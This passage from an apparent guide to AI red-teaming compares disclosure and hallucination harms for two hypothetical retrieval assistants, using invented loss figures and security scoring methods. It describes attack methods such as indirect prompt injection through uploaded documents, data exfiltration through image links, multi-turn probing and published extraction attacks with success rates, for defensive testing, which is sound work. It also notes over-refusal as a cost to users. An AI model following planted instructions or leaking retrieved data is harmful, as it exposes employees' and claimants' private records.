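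All the figures for the two assistants are invented, and both assistants have the same leak probability and the same error rate.

| Yearly figures (invented) | HR assistant | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to leak | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Leak probability | 2% | 2% |
| Leaks | 100 | 100 |
| Loss per leak | $3,000 | $10 |
| Disclosure loss | $300,000 | $1,000 |
| Answers | 200,000 | 600,000 |
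| Error rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share relied on | 30% | 50% |
| Share not caught | 20% | 80% |
| False answers relied on and not caught | 360 | 7,200 |
| Loss per error | $50 | $40 |
| Hallucination loss | $18,000 | $288,000 |

The two assistants have the same failure rates, but disclosure costs the company almost 17 times as much as hallucination, while hallucination costs the agency 288 times as much as disclosure. Measuring only failure rates would miss this difference, which comes from what each assistant can reveal and how easily its users can check an answer.

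Both rankings would stay the same even if the estimates were far off. If employees relied on all 6,000 of the HR assistant's false answers and nobody caught any, the cost would be 6,000 × $50 = $300,000, which would only equal the cost of its leaks. The gap is wide enough that refining the estimates would waste the team's time.

### When the order is too close to call

Suppose the agency lets the benefits assistant open claimants' personal accounts so it can tell them when their next payment is due. A leak could show one claimant another's address, income and medical evidence, so the loss per leak rises from $10 to $3,000. If nothing else changes, the disclosure loss rises from $1,000 to $300,000. Hallucination still costs $288,000, so disclosure is now the larger loss by $12,000, or about 4 per cent.

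A small change in any one of the estimates would close that gap:

| Input | Estimate | Value at which the two harms cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leak probability | 2% | 1.92% |
| Loss per leak | $3,000 | $2,880 |
| Error rate | 3% | 3.125% |
| Share relied on | 50% | 52.1% |
| Share not caught | 80% | 83.3% |
| Loss per error | $40 | $41.67 |

No ordinary test can measure these inputs so precisely. If the team saw 10 leaks in 500 independent attempts, it would estimate a leak rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. The disclosure loss could then be anywhere from $165,000 to $540,000. If the error rate came from 30 false answers in a sample of 1,000, the hallucination loss could be anywhere from about $200,000 to $410,000. To estimate the leak probability to within 0.08 of a percentage point, the team would need roughly 118,000 attempts,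 and it would still have to guess the loss per leak.

Errors in the totals could make the ranking wrong. Suppose each total has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the two errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios). Disclosure would then have about a 53 per cent chance of being the greater harm, hardly better than a coin toss. Under the same assumptions, disclosure is practically certain to be the greater harm for the HR assistant.

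Small errors also compound when a formula multiplies its inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts' estimates with language models' estimates for a model of ransomware attacks. The language models' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, and within 15 per cent in every case. The difference carried through to the total risk, which may have come out too low as a result. If the agency's estimates of the four uncertain inputs to its hallucination loss (everything except the number of answers) were each 6 per cent too low, the estimated loss would be about 22 per cent too low.

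Averaging losses across different kinds of question can cause a much bigger mistake. Suppose 540,000 of the benefits assistant's answers are about simple matters such as office hours, with an error rate of 2 per cent and a loss of $10 per error. The other 60,000 are about complicated claims, with an error rate of 12 per cent and a loss of $310 per error. The average error rate over all answers is 3 per cent, as in the table. If the team also weights the two losses by number of answers, it gets the table's $40 per error and a total of $288,000. But complicated claims are only 10 per cent of the answers and account for 40 per cent of the errors, so the average loss per error is $130. With 50 per cent relied on and 80 per cent not caught for both kinds, the simple answers cost $43,200 and the complicated ones $892,800, a total of $936,000. A team should apply the formula to each kind of question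 separately and add up the results.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests possible sources of better estimates. It uses base rates (how often something has happened in the past), case studies and incident reports, and an expert in the relevant field reviews each scenario in full. The researchers also tested the review process on one cybersecurity expert by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to estimate, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to him. The agency could easily do the same by adding a few absurd figures to the list it gives a benefits adviser. If she approves them all, her approval of the other figures is weak evidence that they are right.

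The same work separates baseline risk, which exists without the AI, from the risk the AI adds. Helpline staff get some answers wrong too, so an agency deciding whether to launch the assistant should subtract the errors claimants would have heard by phone from the errors it expects the assistant to make. This distinction matters less for ranking harms once the assistant is running, because the red team is looking for failures it can fix in the assistant.

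Further refinement is unlikely to settle which harm ranks higher when the gap is 4 per cent, so the agency should treat both as dominant and test seriously for each.

### Scoring methods that avoid dollars

Many security teams instead score threats on fixed scales, so they don't have to estimate the financial cost of a leak. Unlike the general risk rankings, these methods can account for a particular system. But their designers mostly had attackers in mind, and the benefits assistant can give a claimant the wrong deadline without being attacked.

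| Method | What it captures | Can it score a harm with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, feasibility, impact, defence and observability | The whole deployment, including whether staff can reconstruct an incident | Partly, if the team redefines feasibility |
| DREAD | Damage, ease of attack and number of people affected | Only if the team rates an ordinary user instead of an attacker |
| CVSS | The technical severity of a flaw and the conditions for exploiting it | Poorly, since it has no place for reliance or the user's loss |
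| Attack–defence trees | The steps towards an attacker's goal and the defences along the way | Not as designed, though a similar tree can model accidents |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write their score as *R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*). Exposure (*E*) is how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. Feasibility (*F*) covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs, and whether the attack is repeatable. Impact (*I*) includes technical, legal and reputational consequences. Defence maturity (*D*) depends partly on whether anyone has tested the controls and whether they withstand an attacker who adapts. Observability (*O*) is how well the organisation can work out afterwards what happened.

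They don't say what the function *f* is. Two teams could agree on all five factors and still rank the harms differently, so the method works better as a checklist than as a score. It does draw attention to observability, which isn't a separate term in the loss formulas. If the company can't tell which employees saw a salary review, it can't warn the right people or limit the damage.

For typical deployments, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang name confidentiality and integrity as the main concerns for an assistant that searches private documents, and safety and abuse for a public chatbot without tools. This fits the HR assistant well. For the benefits assistant, the team could rate feasibility as very high because any claimant can trigger a false answer by accident. The team would still need to work out separately how many claimants rely on the answer.

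**DREAD** stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A team rates each from 0 to 10 and takes the average. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, used it to score 50 attacks on language models in education. These are their ratings for data leakage and for two kinds of hallucination:

| | Data leakage | Hallucination from small changes to a prompt | Hallucination from random text |
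|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reproducibility | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploitability | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Affected users | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Discoverability | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 8.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Leakage scores higher, though all three have the same damage rating, because it affects more people and the attack is easier. Zahid and colleagues assumed that a skilled attacker causes the hallucination, for example by using the model's internal calculations to choose which words to replace. But a student can get a false answer by asking an ordinary question, which takes no skill. Under the study's definitions, an attack that takes one simple prompt and no expertise gets 10 for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability. If only those three ratings change, the two hallucination scores rise to 9 and 8.5, and hallucination scores as high as leakage or higher.

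Zahid and colleagues say that their ratings are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones. Averaging the ratings is a more basic problem. Suppose a visitor gets the benefits assistant to "leak" a page that the agency has already published. The ratings for damage and people affected are both 0, but the trick is so easy that the other three ratings are 10. The average is 6, a medium risk, even though the leak harms nobody. Multiplication avoids this because a loss of zero makes the product zero.

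**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the standard way to score software flaws. In version 3.1, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. It also depends on whether the damage spreads to other systems and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula combines these factors into a score of up to 10.

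The same threat can therefore get different scores in different systems. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) gives user impersonation a score of 6.4 when the model runs in the cloud and 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device. An attacker can reach a cloud model from anywhere, but needs physical access or malware to reach one on the device.

However, CVSS doesn't capture other differences between deployments. Moia and colleagues point out that a malicious insider gets the same score whether the model runs on a company's own machines or a cloud provider's, although more people have access in the cloud. They also scored only technical impact, not the effect on the business, which varies between companies. A leaked lunch menu and a leaked disciplinary letter could therefore get scores that are much too similar.

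The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Moia and colleagues scored each threat with both CVSS and OWASP's Risk Rating, another common security method. The theft of a user's chat history was low severity under CVSS but high under OWASP.

Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found that CVSS, DREAD and two other methods barely distinguished between 56 attacks on language models. The CVSS entry for how the attacker reaches the system was "network" for 55 of them. The scores were averages of ratings from three language models, and human assessors might have spread them more widely. Bahar and Wazan recommend adding factors for misinformation and for the sensitivity of the data a model was trained on. Similar factors would help separate the two assistants, though the team would need to consider the data the search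 can access as well as the training data.

For agents, OWASP has a scoring system called AIVSS, meant to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or stop using it. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, used the earlier version 0.5:

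AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic amplification) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor

Agentic amplification is a score out of 10 for how much the agent's features make the threat worse. The analysis used a threat maturity of 0.97, because it assessed demonstrations rather than attacks seen in real use, and a mitigation factor of 1. In one calculation, a CVSS score of 8.9 led to an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies an amplification of about 4.1. AIVSS would be useful if the company let the HR assistant send emails without approval, since the score could rise even if the flaw stayed the same. But half of the score still comes from CVSS, so AIVSS also has difficulty with harms that have no attacker.

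An **attack–defence tree** has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways to reach it as branches, and the team attaches defences to the steps they make harder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds these trees for a healthcare assistant, with goals that include manipulating a patient's treatment and leaking medical records. It uses CVSS to score how easy each step is. If the attacker can choose between several options, the easiest one sets the score, and if several steps are all necessary, the hardest one does.

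Four of the five routes to manipulated treatment scored 7.5 out of 10, and so did all three routes to leaked records. The scores match because Nagaraja and Bahsi gave both goals the same impact value and most routes were equally easy, so the match doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally bad. They warn against treating equal scores as equal risks, and recommend the scores mainly for comparing defences.

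The trees do that well. On the prompt injection route to manipulated treatment, protecting one entry point lowered the score from 7.5 to 6.5, because attackers could still use the others. Protecting every entry point lowered it to 5.3, and it stayed there when Nagaraja and Bahsi also required a person to approve risky actions. Restricting the prompts themselves without protecting the entry points lowered it to 5.9. Logs and alerts don't change the score because they don't make an attack harder, although they may reduce the loss afterwards.

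Without an attacker, the steps have to be combined differently, by multiplying their probabilities. The chance that the benefits assistant gives a false answer, someone relies on it and nobody catches it is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 1.2 per cent. Taking only the least likely step would give 3 per cent, which is two and a half times too high. Engineers combine probabilities in the same way in the fault trees they use to study accidents. The hallucination formula is one branch of such a tree with a cost at the end.

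### What expected loss leaves out

The HR assistant's 100 leaks at $3,000 each have the same expected loss as a 1 per cent yearly chance of a single $30 million breach. The company can budget for the small leaks, but the breach could bankrupt it, even though the company would most likely go ten years without one. Finance departments handle this with value at risk, the amount that losses will not exceed in a chosen share of years. The team must choose that share carefully, because the value at risk for the single breach is zero at 95 per cent and $30 million at 99.5 per cent.

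A rare breach can also change a close ranking. If the benefits assistant with account access had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of exposing every account, at a cost of $30 million, the expected disclosure loss would rise by $30,000 a year, more than twice the gap between the two harms. One outdated page about income limits could also mislead thousands of claimants before anyone corrects it, so the agency should consider the worst plausible week as well as the average year.

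**Harms that money measures badly.** The company can estimate what it would pay if Dana sued over the leaked note about her depression, but that amount doesn't measure the harm to her. The agency has the same problem with a claimant who loses her home after a wrong answer. Any dollar value a team invented for these harms would almost entirely determine the result, so it is more honest to list them next to the dollar total in their own units, such as the number of people whose health records could leak or who could lose their homes.

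Even ordinary losses are hard to compare in dollars, because $40 matters more to someone with less money. If the harm depends on the share of income lost, as is commonly assumed, losing $40 from a monthly income of $800 is as bad as losing $400 from $8,000. Ranking harms by dollar amount therefore tends to understate harm to benefit claimants.

**Legal duties** can override the ranking. Before the benefits assistant could open accounts, its expected disclosure loss was only $1,000 a year, but if the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied, the agency would still have to protect whatever claimants typed in. The regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, so the agency wouldn't have to prevent every conceivable leak, but it couldn't skip the protection just because false answers cost more. Accuracy can also be a legal duty, as Air Canada found. A team should identify the tests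 it needs to meet its legal duties before ranking the harms, then use the ranking to direct the rest of its effort.

**Losses that fall on users** are easy for an organisation to overlook because they don't appear in its accounts. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) includes an example that counts lost productivity as the primary loss and fines and court judgments as the secondary loss. It estimates the data-protection part from how the regulator tends to punish breaches, and it acknowledges that the losses of AI users are hard to calibrate. Fines are easier to estimate, but this approach counts a user's loss only if a regulator or court makes the organisation pay for it. When a claimant wrongly believes she is ineligible, the agency saves the money it should have paid her.

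Suppose the agency pays $2,000 of the $3,000 that each leak costs, for legal work and for notifying people, and the claimant bears the rest. Suppose it also bears 5 per cent of the losses from false answers, through appeals and corrections. The totals for the assistant with account access would then divide as follows:

| Who bears the loss (invented figures) | Disclosure | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
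| Agency | $200,000 | $14,400 |
| Claimants | $100,000 | $273,600 |
| Total | $300,000 | $288,000 |

If the agency counted only its own costs, disclosure would look about 14 times as serious as hallucination, but for claimants, hallucination is almost three times as serious as disclosure. Choosing whose losses to count therefore affects the ranking far more than measuring the leak rate more precisely would. Because the agency exists to pay claimants what they are owed, it can hardly justify leaving out their losses.

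## Choose and design tests for each harm

Disclosure is the dominant harm for the HR assistant and hallucination for the benefits assistant. Even knowing this, a tester has more published attacks, and far more possible questions, than she can try. She has to pick the ones that could lead to real damage, then decide how much weight to give each result.

### Start from the damage

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise working back from the possible damage because, in their experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attack techniques.

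For the HR assistant, the bad outcome might be that Dana reads her team's salary review. Someone may have left the folder open, or the search may skip the permission check. The assistant may also repeat something from an earlier conversation with Tom, or use the review in an email it drafts to Dana. For the benefits assistant, the bad outcome might be that a claimant misses an appeal deadline. The page may be out of date, the search may fetch the rules for a different benefit, or the assistant may go along with a claimant's false assumption. Each of these causes can be tested, but a team that began with a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules) would probably test none of them.

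The same approach can rule tests out. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. An attacker can use it to disguise an instruction, but the attack works only if the model can decode it. They call a model that can't decode it "capability constrained" and consider it a waste of resources to test one with encoded attacks. Better models can be more vulnerable in other ways too. Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in retrieval systems, where models that followed instructions better tended to leak more.

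Both assistants run on a capable general model, so a team could rule out few attacks on these grounds. It could rule out more attacks because they require tools or access that the system lacks. For example, the team doesn't need to test whether an attacker can make the benefits assistant email a personnel file.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise trying simple techniques first, because real attackers mostly do. For example, an employee who wants to know a colleague's salary will probably just ask the application for it.

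### How Singapore and Japan chose their tests

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how they decided what to test. Inaccuracy was a priority for 15 of the 17 applications, and inappropriate disclosure of data for only about three. Specific concerns depended on how the application was used. Changi General Hospital worried about wrong facts in its summaries of medical reports, while a company that screens job candidates worried about bias.

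The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how teams choose tests but not whether they chose well. The low figure for disclosure is a little surprising, since 13 of the 17 applications used retrieval. Twelve of the 17 were for staff, and some teams may have assumed that staff could safely see everything.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on the pilot, comes close to making that assumption. It suggests that data leakage could be less of a concern for a medical chatbot because only staff use it. This would be a bad reason to skip leak tests on the HR assistant, since the people who shouldn't see the salary reviews are staff. One firm in the pilot tested for leaks to insiders by trying to make a manufacturer's internal assistant reveal confidential designs and its hidden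 instructions. IMDA also recommends a few simple leak tests even where the risk seems minor, which can help catch this kind of misjudgement.

According to IMDA, no generic benchmark (a fixed set of test questions that anyone can reuse) can cover leakage, because each application has access to different sensitive data. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* does show how to run a ready-made "Data Disclosure" test that grades an application from A to E. An A may be mildly reassuring, but the test's prompts weren't written to target a particular company's sensitive data, such as its salary reviews.

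Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its exercise on a chatbot that, like the HR assistant, answers employees' questions from internal documents. The institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists seven risk scenarios, which the team rated by feasibility and potential harm. In one scenario, a user sees a restricted document because the chatbot's permissions don't match the document's. The team first rated this scenario high-risk, but then lowered its feasibility rating and left it out of the tests, apparently because the system did not manage access rights at all. The team kept a scenario in which an administrator uploads a document that users shouldn't see.

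That choice makes sense when every user can open every document, because there is no boundary between users to break. The main danger is then that the wrong file is added to the system. For the HR assistant, the scenario that the Japanese team dropped should be one of the first to test.

None of the seven scenarios involves an employee who asks an ordinary question and gets a false answer. AISI Japan defines red teaming as testing from an attacker's perspective, so false information appears in the scenarios only when someone enters a malicious prompt or tampers with a document. If the benefits agency copied the list, it would not test for its dominant harm.

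### Tests for disclosure

OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends testing the search separately from the model. The tester sends queries directly to the search index with Dana's credentials and checks whether any passage from the salary review comes back. If one does, the system has failed, even if the model would not have used the passage. The tester should then repeat the query as Priya, who is allowed to read the review, because a broken search that returns nothing to anyone would pass the first test.

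Next, the tester signs in to the chat window as Dana and asks about the salary review directly. She then approaches it through related subjects over several exchanges, because OWASP warns that safeguards that hold on the first exchange may fail by the tenth. With three people and three documents, only two combinations are forbidden (Dana with the salary review, and Tom with the note about Dana's sick leave). A real company has too many combinations to try them all, but it can test one document from each kind of restricted folder with one person who isn't allowed to open it.

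**Traceable fake secrets** make leaks much easier to recognise. For example, the company can invent an employee with a salary of $83,417 and put that figure only in a restricted file. If the figure appears in an answer, it almost certainly came from that file. If the company puts a different figure in each place, such as a personnel file, an old conversation and the hidden instructions, the tester can also tell which one leaked. HD Moore's team used the same idea to trace leaks at AI providers. Using fake secrets also means testers don't have to read their colleagues' real salaries.

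**Planted instructions** test for indirect prompt injection. The tester hides a harmless instruction in a document, such as to include an unusual word, and checks whether the assistant follows it. The document should arrive the way an attacker's would, so a tester posing as a job applicant would upload a CV through the company's recruitment site instead of pasting the text into the chat. OWASP advises confirming that the search returns the document, because an assistant that never received the instruction could appear to have resisted it. Testers should also plant instructions in documents that rank low in the search, since these sometimes reach the model too.

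**Logs and outbound links** need a separate check, because the tester won't see leaks there by reading the answers. After each round, she searches the logs, stored answers and tool requests for the fake secrets. She also inspects the web addresses in the assistant's output, including image addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. OWASP adds a test for old copies. The team deletes or restricts a document, then checks that the search no longer returns it.

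The benefits assistant needs a much shorter version. A tester can type an invented illness into one conversation, then look for it in the logs and in answers to other users.

### Tests for hallucination

Four kinds of question cover most of the ways in which the benefits assistant could mislead a claimant.

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A mother asks whether her payment changes when her son turns 18 | Gives the current rule for her situation |
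| False premise | A claimant asks how to apply for a grant that no longer exists | Tells him that the grant has ended |
| No answer in the sources | A claimant asks about a benefit that another agency runs | Admits that it doesn't know and tells her whom to ask |
| Outdated or conflicting documents | A claimant asks for the income limit while last year's page is still in the search | Gives the limit now in force |

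Ordinary questions should resemble those that claimants ask, including the spelling mistakes. In Singapore's pilot, 13 of the 17 participants had trouble finding or making suitable test data. One firm had a language model write questions from the document that a road-safety chatbot used. This is quick, but every question then has an answer in the document and probably repeats its wording. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI instead worked out types of user with the business, then used human ideas and a language model to produce large numbers of questions. The benefits agency could start with the types of claimant its helpline staff worry about most.

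IMDA recommends checking that an application declines questions outside its subject, and gives the example of asking a shop's chatbot whether parents should be responsible for their children's crimes. For the benefits agency, questions just outside the assistant's subject are more dangerous, because a claimant could easily believe what it tells her about another agency's benefit but is unlikely to rely on it for a view about crime.

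To test for conflicting documents, the team can leave an old page in a copy of the website, ask the question, then remove the page and ask again. Testers should take the correct answers from the rules in force, not from the website.

Checking how the assistant reached a correct answer is also useful because, as IMDA points out, an application can answer correctly even when its search fetched irrelevant documents. If the benefits assistant drew the correct income limit from its training data, it will probably give the wrong one after the rules next change.

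The testing firm Softserve checked the intermediate steps of an application at Changi General Hospital that extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care. Softserve compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, then used ordinary software to work out what the medical guideline recommends for those facts. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows to fix the recommendation step. Many benefit rules are also simple enough to program, so the agency could test its assistant this way. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* covers a test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant. The partners meant the test as a reference for people testing similar systems.

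### How many tests are enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain, whereas it is hard to tell from one harmful model answer how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. A single leak can therefore be enough to show that a boundary is broken, but testing for hallucination requires measuring how often it occurs across many representative questions.

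IMDA advises setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody is tempted to move it later. For severe or irreversible harms, it suggests a "hard gate" that allows no known failures. The company could require that the search return no forbidden passages in any test. For other harms, the mark can be based on how well people used to do the work. The agency could require the assistant to make no more errors than helpline staff do on the same questions. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses, but it treats even one failure on a high-stakes subject as a reason to investigate. If the company used 95 per cent for leaks, it would accept up to 250 a year in its 5,000 opportunities.

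A test with no failures still leaves some doubt. Suppose a tester tries 300 opportunities at random and sees no leak. If the true leak probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. A leak probability of 1 per cent would still mean 50 leaks a year. On the costs used to rank the harms, hallucination would become the HR assistant's bigger problem only if leaks fell below six a year, and showing that they had would take about 2,500 trials without a leak.

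For hallucination, suppose 30 of the benefits assistant's answers to 1,000 representative questions are false. The error rate is 3 per cent, and its 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between about 2 and 4 per cent, or 12,000 to 24,000 false answers a year. The agency would need four times as many questions to halve the margin of error.

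Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. A team could also get 1,000 answers by asking 50 questions 20 times each, but if the assistant gets each question either right every time or wrong every time, the team has tested only 50 questions and the margin would be 4.7 points. AISI Japan recommends repeating the same attack because it may succeed only after several attempts. Repeats are therefore useful in a leak test, but new questions are more useful for estimating an error rate.

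A random sample also contains few of the questions that matter most. In the earlier example, complicated claims made up 10 per cent of the benefits assistant's answers but caused most of the loss. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 of them, and if 12 of those answers were false, the margin on their error rate would be 6.4 points. If the tester instead samples 500 simple questions and 500 complicated ones, the margin for complicated claims falls to 2.8 points. The tester then weights the two rates by their share of real answers (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%). The margin on this overall rate is still about 1.1 points, so the agency gets a much more precise error rate for complicated claims with almost no loss of precision in the overall estimate.

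IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is a reasonable start for finding out what kinds of failure occur, but 50 answers without a failure still leave an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the failure rate.

To have a 99.99 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time, a team needs about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the pilot report wrongly puts the number at about 10,000, and IMDA repeats the figure. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is only 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63).

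### Why neither figure limits an attacker

These calculations apply when people ask questions more or less at random, but an attacker chooses his questions. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the HR assistant reveal a salary. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding it, but an attacker who finds it or reads about it online can use it repeatedly. The benefits assistant's 3 per cent error rate doesn't limit an attacker either, because someone who wants a screenshot of it promising free housing can keep trying until he gets one.

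Zhang and colleagues show how much a result can depend on which attack the tester tries. They ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, against retrieval systems built on various models. Their main measure was how much of the stored text an attack extracted, as a share of the most it could have extracted with that many queries. These are the results for two of the attacks on a collection of company emails:

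| Model | PoR attack | RAG-Thief attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

A team that tested GPT-5.1 only with RAG-Thief, or DeepSeek-V3 only with PoR, might have wrongly concluded that the system was fairly safe. In both cases, the other attack extracted most of what it could.

More testing would narrow this gap but not close it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They advise teams to assume that a model given both private information and untrusted text will reveal the information. The company's most valuable test is therefore the direct test of the search, because if the permission check works, even the best attack in the table could extract only what the attacker was already allowed to read.

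### Grading the answers

In an OWASP example, a tester asks for John's phone number and a program counts any series of digits in the reply as a leak. If the model makes up a number, the program will report a disclosure that never happened. It will also miss a real number written out in words.

For the HR assistant, the tester can avoid this confusion by comparing the answer with the file and with the record of what the search returned.

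| Did the model receive the restricted file? | Does the figure in the answer match the file? | What the tester should record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
| Yes | No | A failed permission check and a hallucination |
| No | No | A hallucination |
| No | Yes | A possible leak by another route, such as chat history |

A lucky guess could also produce the last result, but that is very unlikely with a figure like $83,417. Approximations such as "about $83,000" have to count as matches. Srivastav and colleagues used a language model to judge their tests of graduated disclosure because a program that compares text can't reliably tell a safe summary from a paraphrased secret. People checked a sample of the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them.

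Automated judges are common because human review is slow and expensive. In Singapore's pilot, testers used them for 14 of the 17 applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that automated judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialist fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Benefits law is probably another such field. An automated judge without accurate information on the rules for a widow with two children may mark the assistant's plausible mistake as correct.

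A larger sample doesn't correct a bad judge. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are false, and the judge catches 80 per cent of false answers but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct ones (these numbers are invented). It will flag 24 false answers and about 19 correct ones, so the error rate will appear to be 4.3 per cent. The agency can correct for this if it knows how often the judge makes each mistake:

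true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (4.3% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or about 3 per cent. A benefits adviser could measure the judge's mistakes by preparing a few hundred answers that she knows are right or wrong and seeing how the judge marks them. Checking a random sample of the answers it passed would be much less efficient, because only six of those 957 answers are false.

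The adviser should also check what the judge measures. AI Verify Foundation warns that a "faithfulness" score may mean that the sources support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. An invented appeal deadline would pass the weaker test if the agency's pages never mention a deadline.

An average can also hide the one fact that matters. The foundation's example is a summary of a colonoscopy report that leaves out the number of polyps but still scores well because everything else is there. IMDA suggests splitting an answer into separate claims and calculating two scores:

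precision = correct claims ÷ claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims ÷ claims in the expected answer

If the expected answer contains five claims and the assistant makes four, three of them correct, its precision is 75 per cent and its completeness is 60 per cent. IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, because users can ask again if something is missing. That assumption is risky for the benefits assistant, because a claimant who doesn't know there is a deadline won't think to ask about it.

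### When the assistant refuses too much

An assistant that refused every question would never leak anything or state a falsehood. It would also be useless, so a team has to count refusals along with failures. Suppose the agency tells the benefits assistant to answer only when it is certain, and tests it on the same 1,000 questions before and after the change:

| Result (invented figures) | Before | After |
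|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 920 | 588 |
| False answers | 30 | 12 |
| Refusals of questions it couldn't answer | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals of questions it could have answered | 0 | 350 |

False answers fall from 3 per cent of all questions to 1.2 per cent, mostly because the assistant answers fewer questions. Among the questions it does answer, the error rate falls only from 3.2 to 2 per cent. 350 people who could have had an answer now have to ring the helpline or give up.

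The testers at Changi Airport measured this problem by calculating the share of refused requests that the airport's chatbot should have been able to answer from its documents. For the benefits assistant after the change, that share would be 350 out of 400, or 88 per cent. The agency should also report wrongful refusals as a share of all questions, because a chatbot that wrongly refused three questions a year and rightly refused one would score 75 per cent even though it caused little trouble.

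For the HR assistant, a tester can ask each question once as someone allowed to see the answer and once as someone who isn't. Only the person without permission should get a refusal. If Priya, the payroll manager, can't get the salary review either, the company has stopped the leak by blocking her main use of the system.

A fix for disclosure can cause hallucination. Srivastav and colleagues added the disclosure policy to the instructions of a model they had trained on example answers about company records. Leaks fell from 56 to 34 per cent, but correct answers fell from 97 to 23 per cent, because the model began to contradict the records and add details that they didn't support. Zhang and colleagues found that a fix for hallucination, keeping a model's answers closer to the retrieved documents, can make it leak more of them. The company and the agency should therefore run both sets of tests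 on the same version of their assistant, even if they care mainly about one harm.

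## Divide the testing effort and revise it when the system changes

A team should spend each hour of testing wherever it will remove the most loss. Leaks from the HR assistant cost almost 17 times as much as its false answers, but leak tests don't necessarily deserve 17 times as many hours, because testers usually find the obvious faults first. After two weeks of leak tests, another day may find nothing, while a day spent on untried questions about leave may well find a costly mistake.

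### How to split 100 hours

Suppose a team spends *h* hours testing for a harm with an expected yearly loss of *L*, and fixes what it finds. A simple model of the result is:

loss removed = *L* × *m* × (1 − e^(−*h*/20))

The fixable share, *m*, is the part of the loss that would disappear if the team found and fixed everything it could. With these numbers, 20 hours of testing remove about 63 per cent of the fixable loss, 40 hours remove 86 per cent and 60 hours remove 95 per cent. The 20-hour figure is invented, like the losses, but a team could estimate its own by recording when it found each fault in each round of testing.

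The value of one more hour is the slope of that curve:

value of the next hour = (*L* × *m* ÷ 20) × e^(−*h*/20)

If the next hour is worth more on disclosure than on hallucination, the team gains by moving an hour across. It can stop when the two values are equal. If *m* is the same for both harms, it cancels out:

*L*₁ × e^(−*h*₁/20) = *L*₂ × e^(−*h*₂/20)

Taking logarithms gives *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 20 × ln(*L*₁ ÷ *L*₂). Since the hours add up to 100:

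*h*₁ = 50 + 10 × ln(*L*₁ ÷ *L*₂)

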